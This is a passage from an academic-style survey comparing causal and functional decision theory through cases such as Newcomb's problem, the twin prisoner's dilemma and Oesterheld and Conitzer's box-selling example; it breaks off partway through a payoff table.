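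In Parfit's other main example, which he calls Schelling's Case, a robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats are now useless and gets ready to leave. Meanwhile, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to keep them. These acts do no good, since the robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does. On Gauthier's view, they are rational because they come from a disposition that is very much in the man's interests. Parfit thinks they are obviously crazy but that taking the drug was rational, and he calls this *rational irrationality*.

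A defender of FDT can point out that her theory doesn't endorse the beatings, because the robber isn't responding to a forecast of them. But this defense relies on FDT's own account of what depends on what, not on the principle that good dispositions produce rational acts. To argue from what CDT tells people to adopt, she needs that principle or something close to it, and the robbery is a counterexample.

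Parfit also reports an objection from Shelly Kagan that applies to CDT with little change. If CDT is true, any theory that contradicts it about which acts are rational is false, and if CDT is false, its recommendation about which theory to adopt doesn't matter. So CDT's recommendation to adopt another theory is no evidence that the other theory is true. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards people for holding false beliefs about rationality, and he agreed that the beliefs would still be false. Parfit's example is a demon who rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie.

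Lewis made a similar argument about nuclear deterrence, holding that it could be rational to form the intention to retaliate but irrational to retaliate. Gauthier replied that we can't consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit sides with Lewis, on the ground that such policies don't require the acts. The intention protects the country, and the driver's belief that the hitchhiker will pay gets her the lift, so the payment itself is only an unwelcome side effect.

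This is uncomfortable for the causal theorist, because a hitchhiker who is convinced that paying would be irrational may be unable to sincerely intend to pay. Gauthier thought that people in such positions might have this difficulty. Parfit allows that they might need drugs or hypnosis, or might have to persuade themselves of a false theory of rationality. He says that believing the false theory would then be good for them, but that it would be only a useful illusion. The causal theorist in the desert may therefore die because she has no way to make herself intend to pay. She can call this a misfortune rather than a mistake, as she does with the empty box.

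Edward McClennen's *resolute chooser* is meant to need no hypnotist. She adopts the plan that looks best at the time, resolves to follow it, and later carries it out because she resolved to. Greene observes that this helps only people who know about the prediction in advance. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent first hears of the predictor when the boxes are already in front of her, so she has made no resolution and takes both. Greene thinks a theory that aims at success should instead base her choice on what she *would* have resolved to do, as Meacham's does. But this requires an agent who made no resolution to act as though she had.

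Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, surveys arguments that a rational agent can stick to a plan against her present preferences. Some rely on the idea that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. That may work for someone who would lose time or nerve by thinking again, but an agent in front of two boxes has all the time she needs. Others infer from the benefits of a deliberative procedure that it is rational to act as the procedure directs. This repeats Gauthier's step for ways of deliberating, and a causal theorist can ask for the same missing reason.

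### Does the right theory endorse itself?

Yudkowsky and Soares object more directly that we would expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. They report that some causal theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept that CDT doesn't do this and consider the resulting inconsistency over time rational.

A theory can be true even if it implies that people should replace it. Parfit shows this for the self-interest theory, on which an act is rational if it can be expected to be best for the agent. Self-interested people may do better if they come to care about something else. If so, the theory implies that they should change, even though some of what they do afterwards will be irrational. CDT can likewise recommend adopting a theory that leads to one-boxing, while still implying that one-boxing is irrational. Under CDT, whether to adopt a theory depends on the effects of adopting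 it, as with any other act, so CDT would be inconsistent if it didn't recommend the change.

No theory endorses itself in every situation. If someone will pay $1,000,000 to anyone who follows alphabetical decision theory, then CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend becoming a follower. A commenter on *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a LessWrong post, remarks that one could be taxed for being one program and not another, or because pi is less than 10, and that a standard that counts such taxes doesn't measure how well anyone decides. A defender of FDT will answer, correctly, that CDT fails to endorse itself even in fair problems. This may well be a defect, but a causal theorist has no reason to think that only a true theory could avoid it.

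FDT's defenders also have their own reason not to rely on CDT's endorsement. CDT recommends adopting a successor theory that treats two identical forecasts differently if one was made before the change of theory and the other after it. They don't think this successor is correct, and Soares and Fallenstein offer it as an example of a bad theory. So FDT's defenders can't hold that a theory is rational because CDT recommends adopting it.

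### Selling boxes to causal theorists

In Newcomb's problem the two-boxer ends up poor, but she never had a way to leave with more than she got. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for a case where the reply about unequal opportunities isn't available, because the causal theorist loses money she could have kept by walking away.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time. He has no coin or other random device whose outcome she can't foresee.

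| Seller's forecast | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| He buys box 1 | $0 | $3 |
| He buys box 2 | $3 | $0 |
| He buys neither | $3 | $3 |

Whichever box he buys, it contains $3 only if the seller predicted wrongly, and the chance of that is 25%. Since a box costs $1, he loses an average of 25 cents (0.25 × $3 − $1), whereas he would lose nothing by not buying.

Under CDT, he should nevertheless buy a box. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that she forecast box 1, box 2 and neither. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box is at least 50% likely to contain the $3. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box.

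The causal theorist can't blame this loss on what the seller put in the boxes. If we hold the contents fixed, as she says we should, three in four such buyers would have been $1 better off buying nothing, and the fourth would have been $2 worse off. On average, buyers would have been 25 cents better off buying nothing. In Newcomb's problem, the same comparison always favours taking both boxes.

Still, this isn't quite a loss by the standard CDT applies at the moment of choice, because the buyer expects to gain given probabilities that don't yet reflect which box he is about to buy. He agrees with the seller that his box is worth 75 cents only after he has paid. Oesterheld and Conitzer recognise that the meaning of "expected" is part of the dispute, so they add a second version that doesn't depend on it.

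The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. She doesn't try to forecast whether he will accept, and he has no way on Monday to bind himself to a choice on Tuesday. He knows he will buy a box if he gets the chance, and he expects, as an outsider would, to lose 25 cents on average by doing so. Under CDT, he should therefore pay the 20 cents.

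He is now 20 cents poorer whatever the seller forecast. If he had refused both offers, he would have lost nothing. A causal theorist has to admit that this is a loss by her own standard, because it doesn't depend on how anyone calculates expectations. With a perfect forecaster, even the first version produces a certain loss of $1, which the buyer could foresee before paying.

She doesn't have to admit that the buyer chose irrationally on Monday, because paying 20 cents was his best option given what he was going to do on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree, and note that someone who followed EDT on Monday but expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay. They blame Tuesday's purchase, which CDT recommends.

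### What can a causal theorist say?

The buyer might deny that anyone could predict her well enough, but the seller only has to do slightly better than chance if she lowers the prize. With forecasts that are right 60% of the time, the seller could put $2.20 in the boxes instead of $3. By CDT's calculation, one of them would still be worth $1.10 or more, and the buyer would lose 12 cents on average. People are that predictable in rock-paper-scissors, where one online program had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost after playing about 2.2 million. A computer program whose code the seller has read would be even more predictable.

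The buyer would gain 50 cents on average if he chose a box by tossing a coin whose result the seller couldn't foresee. But CDT never requires him to toss one, because it rates tossing the coin as at best equal to choosing a box himself. If the seller watches him and empties both boxes when she sees a coin, tossing it *causes* him to lose, and CDT forbids it.

A causal decision theorist might instead reply that we shouldn't expect CDT's advice to be consistent over time. In Newcomb's problem, she would pay to bind herself before the forecast and refuse afterwards, and few philosophers hold that against her. But in that case she has lost her influence over the box in the meantime. Here the forecast is already in place on Sunday, and the only change between Monday and Tuesday is that she goes from predicting her choice to making it, which is a poor reason to pay to avoid that choice.

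Schwarz's post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses a related argument of Ahmed's. Two-boxers often rely on the principle that you shouldn't make a choice if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed thinks that anyone who accepts this for single choices should accept it for sequences of choices, and he gives a case of his own in which CDT violates the sequential version. He says that if causal theorists reject that version, the original is left "completely unmotivated". They can reply that nobody chooses a whole sequence at once, and that on Monday the buyer can't choose what he will do on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer advise some caution about judging theories by problems with several decisions in them, though they doubt that such caution will rescue CDT.

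A causal theorist could also amend her theory, for example by requiring that an act be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best once she knows she will do it. No option is ratifiable in the first version of the seller's offer. If the buyer knows that he will take box 1, box 2 looks better, and vice versa. If he knows that he will take neither, both boxes are probably full, so taking one looks better.

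Another amendment tells him to follow the policy he would have committed to before his first decision. He then refuses to pay the 20 cents, since buying nothing is a better policy than opting out. But he may still buy a box on Tuesday, because the seller's forecast was already in place on Monday. This amendment also makes the advice about Newcomb's problem depend on trivial details. It tells someone to take one box if, the day before the predictor examined her, she decided whether to eat a peppermint, and to take both if she had no such decision to make.

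A more promising amendment is to let the buyer use several sets of probabilities, perhaps including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is. He judges each purchase by the set that makes it look worst. He then buys neither box, but still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since that is better by $1,000 on any probabilities. The drawback is that he may turn down each of two bets even though he is sure that at least one will win.

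None of this favours FDT over EDT. A functional theorist supposes that her decision function outputs "buy box 1", infers that the seller probably foresaw this and left the box empty, and declines. An evidential theorist declines because buying a box would be evidence that it is empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer say that one-boxing theories in general avoid the loss, and that defenders of any of them could cite the loss against CDT.

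A defender of FDT might hope to rule out EDT separately. Soares and Fallenstein describe an investor who thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher plays the same trick as in XOR blackmail and asks for $100 million. If the investor follows EDT, it gets the message whenever there is no scandal, pays each time, and loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million if it refuses.

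By causal standards this is a terrible policy. But the two schemes together don't rule out every alternative to FDT. A causal theorist with several sets of probabilities can protect her money from both and go on taking two boxes. She won't buy a box from the seller, and she won't pay the researcher, because paying him can't prevent a scandal.

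## Arguing from what a decision controls

A defender of FDT can also leave winnings aside and argue that CDT is wrong about what would happen if an agent chose differently. An agent has to compare her options by asking what would happen if she chose each one, so if CDT is a poor guide to that question, she has a reason to distrust its advice.

### A perfect predictor's mistake

Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument with Carl, a follower of CDT who faces a predictor that never errs. Carl takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. When asked what would have happened if he had taken only box B, he imagines changing his act and its effects while everything else stays the same, so he pictures the box empty. He says he is glad he took both, but in the scenario he imagined, a predictor he knows to be perfect has made a mistake.

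If the predictor is only 99% accurate, Carl's scenario is possible but still odd. He expects to take both boxes, so he is 99% sure that box B is empty. He is still 99% sure of this when he supposes that he takes one box, so he supposes that the predictor has only a 1% chance of being right.

The argument needs a premise about hypotheticals, the scenarios an agent imagines in order to compare her options. FDT itself violates one possible premise, that hypotheticals should preserve every connection the agent knows of between her choice and the rest of the world. If every smoker had the lesion and no abstainer did, a follower of FDT would still suppose that she could abstain and have the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an agent who takes $100 rather than $1 only when a cosmic ray has struck her brain, in which case she has to pay $1,000 for a check-up. They think she should ignore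 this correlation and take the $100.

Defenders of functional decision theory therefore need a reason to keep the link between choice and forecast while dropping the others. They argue that an accurate forecast must agree with the choice as a matter of logic, just as two working calculators must agree on the same sum. This agreement doesn't require a shared history, since both calculators would display 7336 for 6288 + 1048 even if humans had built one and aliens the other, on opposite sides of the universe.

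If the calculator in Paris displayed 7337, however, it would presumably be broken, and the one in Tokyo would still display 7336. Both displays change only if we suppose that the sum itself is different. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that choosing differently is like changing the sum rather than breaking one calculator.

### Reasoning that two people share

The psychological twin case provides the best reason. Yudkowsky and Soares have a prisoner say that the question is how "this very course of reasoning" should conclude. As she deliberates, she is working out which choice the considerations support, and they support the same choice for her twin. To imagine that she alone reaches a different conclusion, she has to imagine that one of their brains misfires, and a misfire isn't an option she can choose.

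Soares and Levinstein's slogan is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." They argue that you control your algorithm, since you are free to cooperate or defect, and that you also control your twin's algorithm, since it is the same as yours.

This inference is too quick. A pianist who controls her own performance of a sonata doesn't control another pianist's performance of it. Unlike the pianists, though, the twins are guaranteed to agree. A reader of Schwarz's post mentions a 1991 paper by the philosopher John Leslie, who imagined someone throwing a stone at a bird while her perfect clone faces the same choice. On his view, when she kills her bird, she *ensures* that the clone's bird dies too. A causal theorist can accept this use of "ensure" and still ask why the death of the clone's bird should matter to her choice if she doesn't cause it.

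Soares and Levinstein try to persuade her with cases where they think the right answer is obvious. In Death on Olympus, Death has perfectly predicted where the agent will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. The agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501.

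| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Go to Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing is worse than going to either city, so CDT rules it out. But the agent is certain that Death will be wherever she goes, so she expects to get nothing in either city and $500 on the mountain. FDT recommends climbing.

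In this case, the agent's own expectations are enough to make climbing look sensible, so we don't need to compare followers of different theories. But EDT recommends climbing too, so the case supports keeping the correlation with Death without supporting FDT's explanation of it. Soares and Levinstein reject EDT because of XOR blackmail, but a causal theorist will agree with them about that case.

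A causal decision theorist may not agree with Soares and Levinstein about Olympus. Schwarz says most causal theorists deny that CDT goes wrong in the well-known cases its critics cite. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, objects that Soares and Levinstein give no formal motivation for saying that CDT gets Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus wrong. He makes the same complaint about Joyce's conviction that CDT gets Newcomb's problem right.

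### Is it any easier to control an act?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect critics to call FDT's followers deluded for acting as though they could control mathematical functions and past events. They reply that CDT's followers are open to the same charge. In a deterministic world, a physical agent can really perform only one act, yet a follower of CDT imagines performing others, just as a follower of FDT imagines other outputs of a function that can really give only one. They conclude that any principled objection to the idea of controlling the function also applies to the idea of controlling the act.

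Even if this is right, it only defends FDT against an objection. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that the difficulty about control can't help us decide between the theories.

Schwarz denies that the theories are in the same position, because CDT doesn't require anyone to suppose something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares think that Carl imagines a different act while holding fixed how his decision function behaves. Schwarz questions this. When we consider what would happen if Carl took one box, he says, we imagine that Carl also *decides* to take one box. Something in his brain might have gone differently after the predictor examined him, which may conflict with the actual past or the laws of nature but isn't a contradiction. By contrast, nothing that might have happened in anyone's brain could make the same function give a different output for the same input.

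Sjölander shows how to make such suppositions precise. He describes the world with a list of equations, each of which determines one variable from its causes and a random term. To suppose a different act, we replace the equation for the act with one that simply sets the act we want to consider, which leaves the earlier forecast unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares' complaint is partly right, because the equation we remove describes how the agent's earlier state leads to her act. But removing an equation about one person's behaviour is much less drastic than denying a truth of arithmetic.

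A defender of FDT could answer that hypotheticals needn't describe possible worlds. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to notes on scratch paper, which an agent uses to evaluate her options and then throws away. This view is reasonable, but it makes Carl's hypothetical harder to criticise. If imagining an impossible scenario can be a good way to evaluate options, Carl may be evaluating his well when he imagines that a perfect predictor has erred.

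Schwarz also appeals to ordinary English, in which we would say that a person who can see that a box is empty would get nothing if she took only that box. He thinks this reading is more natural than Horgan's backtracking one, especially if the predictor is less reliable. He therefore advises Yudkowsky and Soares to stop claiming that she would get a million if she took one box, and to talk only about what would be true if FDT recommended taking one box.

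Schwarz's point weakens the argument from control, even though how people use "would" can't settle what they should do. The argument gets much of its appeal from our ordinary idea of what is up to us, and on that idea, an agent who can see that a box is empty has no control over whether it is full. If FDT's defenders take Schwarz's advice, they need some other reason to care what would be true if FDT gave a different recommendation.

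### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

They also have to explain how such a supposition works. Schwarz points out that mathematicians suppose falsehoods in proofs by contradiction, but then accept whatever follows, including the contradiction. If FDT's suppositions worked like that, anything would follow from them. Supposing that FDT recommended two-boxing would imply, for example, that box B is empty, but also that it contains a million and a round square.

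MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, he imagines a world with no atoms and nothing of value. Imagining such a world doesn't help someone choose between boxes.

It isn't even clear what the supposition means. The blog post *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists several things it could mean for that sum not to be 7336, such as addition having an exception for those two numbers, or "1048" being the name of a different number. Similarly, if FDT recommended two-boxing, it might have an exception for this one problem, or "FDT" might be the name of a different theory. Schwarz asks whether FDT's recommendations in other problems would stay the same. If they wouldn't, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

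One might try to avoid impossible suppositions by having the agent imagine that she used a different decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares considered this and found that it didn't help, because the predictor has modelled the function she actually uses. She would also have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like the other one.

Schwarz suggests that the agent suppose only that she is the kind of agent who takes one box. This could have been true, and it works in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor responds to what kind of agent she is. But in a prisoner's dilemma with her twin, if she supposes that she is the kind who cooperates, it doesn't follow that her twin is too. She would have to suppose that about her twin as well, and a causal theorist will ask why she should.

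Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They note that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, without knowing whether it is. An agent who is still deliberating doesn't know what her decision function will output, so she might reason about it in the same way. But asking what else is probably true given an unproved statement is closer to what EDT recommends. Demski, in his comments on MacAskill's critique, says that a technique called logical induction can assign sensible probabilities to such statements. He adds that it has so far produced only a version of EDT for mathematical uncertainty, which agrees with FDT in some problems but not in general.

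Computer programs can also respond to logical connections without supposing anything false. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies programs that act on what they can prove about each other. One, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a sufficiently short proof that its opponent will cooperate. Its proof system proves only true statements, so DupocBot never cooperates with a program that will defect. When it plays against a copy of itself, the copy will cooperate only if DupocBot's own proof search succeeds. The proofs of all the results are computer-checked in the language Lean.

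DupocBot shows that two programs can depend on each other logically in a rigorous sense, but it follows a fixed rule and doesn't compare options. A program that compared its options by proving what would follow from each could run into the *five-and-ten problem*, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses. Choosing between $5 and $10, the program might prove that if it takes the $10, it will get nothing. It then takes the $5, which makes the statement true, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false.

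*Contaminated Worlds Theory* tries to use Schwarz's objection. If anything follows from a false supposition about what FDT recommends, we could suppose of each option in turn that FDT recommends it, discard every option that leads to a contradiction, and conclude that FDT recommends the one that remains. The blogger admits that this probably won't work. The method also presupposes that FDT already recommends something, when the suppositions were meant to determine what it recommends.

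CDT may have a similar problem. Demski argued that it must, because physics is mathematics, so a supposition about a physical event is ultimately a mathematical one. Another commenter replied that we can describe a physical system mathematically and still say exactly what it means to change its state. Demski then withdrew the argument.

He also made a more modest point, which he credits to Yudkowsky, that CDT and FDT both begin with a map of what depends on what. But as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, Pearl has explained how to discover causes by observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Soares and Fallenstein weren't even sure it is meaningful to ask which laws of logic a false supposition would violate.

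This matters much more when the other party is only somewhat like the agent than when the two are exact twins, because with exact twins anyone can see which outputs go together.

### Which processes run her algorithm?

MacAskill doubts there is any fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours except that it puts a minus sign in front of positive answers and leaves it off negative ones. The calculator computes the same function as ours if the sign means "positive" in that country, but a different function if it means "negative". He thinks the machine's physical workings don't determine which function it computes. In the same way, whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm would depend on how we chose to interpret the predictor.

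A commenter replied that the two calculators correspond exactly, and that FDT requires only this. If a simulation says "deux boîtes" whenever the agent says "two boxes", she can compare the outcome when both choose one box with the outcome when both choose two.

This seems right about the calculators, but MacAskill raises another worry. On most accounts of computation, a single process runs many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to run the same algorithm as the agent, and she would then have to suppose that the economy changes with her decision. Demski agrees that a good account of computation should rule this out. He also thinks we need facts about computation for other purposes, such as saying whether an animal is suffering. But a causal theorist could accept such facts without letting them guide her choices.

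MacAskill's other objection is that most predictors wouldn't need to run anything like the agent's algorithm. If Scottish people tended to take one box and English people two, a predictor could beat chance just by knowing the agent's nationality. FDT would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. He concludes that FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate the theory.

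Several commenters accept this and say that taking both boxes is right against such a predictor. Soares and Levinstein agree. In their example, the predictor looks only at eye colour, and 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. They say a blue-eyed follower of FDT should take both boxes too.

But Soares and Levinstein treat another predictor differently. They say that Death might not model anyone and might just look up people's locations in an appointment book. As long as the agent thinks the book is reliable, they say, its contents depend on her decision procedure. A predictor who looks at eye colour could also be reliable, so reliability can't be enough for this dependence. They admit that they need a more general theory of when a prediction depends on an algorithm. They add that we can partly infer such dependencies from the agent's conditional probabilities, but EDT bases its recommendations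 on those probabilities.

MacAskill also finds it implausible that a tiny change in how the forecast comes about could change which act is rational. Commenters reply that any theory's advice can change suddenly when one option becomes better than another. If dependence comes in degrees, FDT's advice would change at a sensible point. Taking one box costs $1,000, so it is worthwhile if the agent's output changes the probability of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points. But nobody has explained how to measure how much a forecast depends on an algorithm.

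Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that any predictor we could actually build would sort people into categories, and that it is rational to take both boxes when facing such a predictor. He thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the agent can't tell whether she is real or simulated. Taking one box costs her $1,000 if she is real, but if she is simulated, it *causes* the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box for the real agent. If the two possibilities are equally likely and she cares how much the real agent gets, her expected gain from taking one box is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so CDT also recommends taking one box.

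If Neal is right, FDT's advice about Newcomb's problem is most convincing where ordinary causation already supports it. He also considers a predictor who runs three imperfect simulations and follows the majority. The agent then gains eight cents on average by randomising, with a 99.98% chance of taking one box. He infers that we shouldn't treat the real and simulated agents as one person who must always make the same choice. A functional theorist can agree, because the agents could share a function that outputs a probability and still act differently.

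Neal's reasoning doesn't apply to exact twins in separate rooms, since neither is a simulation whose choice affects what the other receives. He recommends defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, but he is considering two people who share only general characteristics. So exact twins are still the best case for saying that an agent controls something she doesn't cause.

### Choosing between kinds of dependence

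The argument about twins doesn't rely on how well a theory's followers fare. A prisoner might cooperate because she accepts that she is choosing how a shared course of reasoning ends, without knowing whether people who cooperate are richer. A causal theorist can reply that the prisoner's deliberation and her twin's are separate events. The prisoner can suppose that hers ends differently because she weighs one consideration a little differently, while her twin weighs it as before. This breaks the stipulation that the twins reason alike, but the causal theorist thinks that is fine when the prisoner is considering an act she may not perform.

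Yudkowsky and Soares address this disagreement by appealing to agents' success rather than by saying more about deliberation. When they compare the two kinds of hypothetical, they grant that both "contain impossibilities" and say that "the only difference is a practical one". They defend imagining different outputs of one's decision function on the ground that an agent who does so will do better. Their CDT follower, Carl, complains that predictors punish rationality, while their FDT follower, Fiona, gets rich. A causal theorist can object, as she did before, to using agent success to decide which kind of dependence should guide choice.

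Soares and Levinstein rely less on judging theories by how their followers fare, but they still do it when discussing the man who might shoot a despot. If people who shoot almost always have the lesion and miss, CDT's followers still shoot a quarter of the time and average −7.5, while people who never shoot get 0. Soares and Levinstein say doing predictably worse in this way seems irrational.

People keep returning to success because it seems to show which hypotheticals are correct. According to *Embedded Agency*, this seems easy when we look at a problem from outside, because we can put different agents into it and see which one does well. An agent inside the problem can't do this. To swap agents, we must also have divided the world into the agent and everything else, and the dispute over the twin's dilemma is partly about which side of that division the twin belongs on.

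In the transparent-box problem, FDT's defenders can't rely on the complaint about Carl's imagination. A follower of FDT who sees a million dollars in box B evaluates taking both boxes by imagining that box B is probably empty. If hypotheticals should respect what an agent knows, hers is worse than Carl's, because she can see that the box is full. A functional theorist can explain that she is choosing how to respond to full boxes, and that the predictor forecast this response before filling them. But this doesn't explain why she should disregard what she sees. The argument from control therefore gives her much more reason to cooperate with an exact twin than to leave behind $1,000 that she can see.

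## Evaluating agents and acts separately

Defenders of FDT might be right about what kind of agent to be while causal theorists are right about which acts are rational. MacAskill recommends a similar view near the end of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks academic decision theorists have said too little about what sort of agent to become, and he credits the community around FDT with taking that question seriously.

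### Global causal decision theory

On MacAskill's view, the right act, character, disposition or rule is the one that maximises expected utility, and the same standard applies to anything else we might evaluate. If we calculate expected utility causally, the result is *global CDT*.

He says that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act, at least if the other player would use the money poorly. But it may still be right to be the sort of person who cooperates. This could be true of someone who will face many such dilemmas, who is given chances to cooperate only if she has cooperated before, or whose character others can discern without watching her play. He thinks similar points apply to blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker.

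In Newcomb's problem, global CDT favours a disposition to take one box, if the predictor hasn't yet examined the agent, but it also favours the act of taking both. These verdicts are consistent, because one is about a disposition and the other about an act, but nobody can satisfy both, since a person with the right disposition will do the wrong thing. MacAskill doesn't like to call this "rational irrationality", because the irrational act comes from a rational disposition and no single thing is both rational and irrational.

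So a causal theorist can give FDT's followers credit for everything their disposition causes, but she will still disagree with FDT's defenders about some agents. For example, MacAskill's reasons for being a cooperator all concern effects on other people, so they don't apply to psychological twins who are already in separate rooms.

Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* raises two other objections to global CDT. Schmied thinks FDT appeals because it rests on a single idea, to act as you would have committed yourself to act, which global CDT replaces with separate verdicts on personalities, dispositions and rules. He also thinks global CDT fails in counterfactual mugging if the coin toss was determined all along. Once the agent knows she has lost, she also knows that she could never have won, so even a disposition to pay looks like a pure loss. A causal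 theorist can readily accept this, since she never thought the agent should pay.

### "What if everyone did that?"

MacAskill mentions another way to keep some of the spirit of FDT, modelled on rule consequentialism. The right rules would be those that produce the best outcome if all agents follow them, and the right act would be whatever those rules require. Unlike global CDT, this would make cooperating the right *act* in many dilemmas, but he considers it less promising.

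Greene and Levinstein think that rule consequentialism is mistaken even in ethics. Their paper *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* starts with Molly, who wants Stephen to become president because she thinks he would do more for people's welfare. One vote is very unlikely to decide the election, and getting to the polls is a nuisance, so she considers staying home. An act consequentialist, who judges each act by its own consequences, may have to accept her reasoning. Many people would instead ask her what would happen if everyone stayed home.

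Suppose Stephen will win by 20,000 votes if all his supporters turn out, his victory is worth 1,000,000 units of welfare, and an afternoon at home is worth one unit. If only Molly stays home, he still wins and she gains one unit. If 50,000 supporters reason exactly as she does and all stay home, he loses, so they gain 50,000 units in total but lose the 1,000,000 from his victory.

Rule consequentialists handle this by evaluating moral codes. In Brad Hooker's version, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code that would do the most good if 90% of each new generation internalized it. He can't use 100%, because then there would be nobody to deter, rules about punishment would have only downsides, and the best code would leave them out. But 90% looks arbitrary, and Hooker worries about what counts as an overwhelming majority. Others have proposed averaging a code's value over every level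 of acceptance, or picking the code with the highest value at any one level. Greene and Levinstein think such repairs lead further away from Molly's question, which isn't about what would happen if we taught the next generation to stay home.

Their *generalised act consequentialism* still evaluates acts, but it changes what counts as depending on an act by including "algorithmic dependence" (roughly, dependence between the outputs of different agents' decision procedures). On this view, Molly should consider the votes of everyone whose procedure gives the same answer as hers. So a theory can recommend cooperation without first evaluating agents or rules, and FDT needn't be a disguised form of rule consequentialism.

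The paper also suggests that FDT can draw support from the feeling that Molly ought to vote, which has nothing to do with who ends up richer. A causal theorist may well share that feeling but can put it down to fairness, and it doesn't seem to follow algorithmic dependence very closely. If everyone else votes out of habit, whatever Molly's reasoning concludes, their votes don't depend on hers in Greene and Levinstein's sense, yet she still seems to take advantage of them if she doesn't vote. In the twin's dilemma, where each prisoner cares only about her own payoff, it is much less clear that a moral feeling about free riding is a guide to what is rational for her.

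### Which agent should one build?

An engineer designing an agent has good reason to care how it will fare. Schwarz grants this but points out that the engineer can change what the agent wants as well as how it decides.

In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, Twinky and her clone each serve five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Suppose Twinky cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own. If the clone stays silent, they serve two years in total when Twinky stays silent and ten when she confesses. If the clone confesses, they serve ten in total either way. Staying silent is never worse and sometimes better, so CDT recommends it.

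Pride can do the same for blackmail. Schwarz imagines Donald, who would rather expose both himself and his blackmailer than submit. Under CDT, he should then refuse, and a blackmailer who knows what he is like will leave him alone. In mechanical blackmail, though, a follower of CDT will refuse only if her pride is so strong that giving in would hurt her as much as losing another $999,000. She then loses $900 on average, the same as a follower of FDT.

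A defender of FDT can reply that pride and equal concern for both players are too indiscriminate. Suppose a blackmailer sends the letter to everybody without predicting how anyone will respond. A follower of FDT pays the $1,000, because a different decision wouldn't have prevented the letter, while the proud agent refuses and loses the million. Similarly, an agent who cares equally about both players will cooperate with a stranger who is certain to defect. An engineer could try to restrict the pride to blackmailers who chose their victim because they expected her to pay, but at some point it may be simpler to build an agent that follows FDT.

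Even so, Schwarz's examples make an agent's success weaker evidence for the theory it follows. An agent's behaviour depends on both its theory and its values, so an engineer who judges agents by the dollars they earn may find that two very different combinations do equally well. Counting utility instead doesn't help, because the proud agent's utility and the selfish agent's depend on different things. Schwarz says that for a world like ours he would build a CDT agent that cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

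### A population of agents

Schwarz raises his examples partly to explain why evolution might have produced people who cooperate and resist threats. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) uses simulated evolution to argue for FDT. Topper suggests starting with about 10,000 agents of several types and pairing them at random for 100 rounds of a game. The program then copies 1% of the agents, with higher earners more likely to be chosen, and removes 1%, with lower earners more likely to be chosen. It also switches 0.1% to a random new type, and the cycle repeats.

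The first of his three games is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. A third of the agents always defect, a third always cooperate, and a third follow FDT. The defectors represent followers of CDT, who would always defect here. Before choosing, each agent sees a signal of the other's type. The signal is right 90% of the time and otherwise equally likely to indicate either of the other two types.

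An FDT agent has good reason to cooperate when the signal says that the other agent also follows FDT, and to defect otherwise. If all of them do this, the average payoffs in the first generation are:

| | Against a defector | Against a cooperator | Against an FDT agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 4 | 10 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
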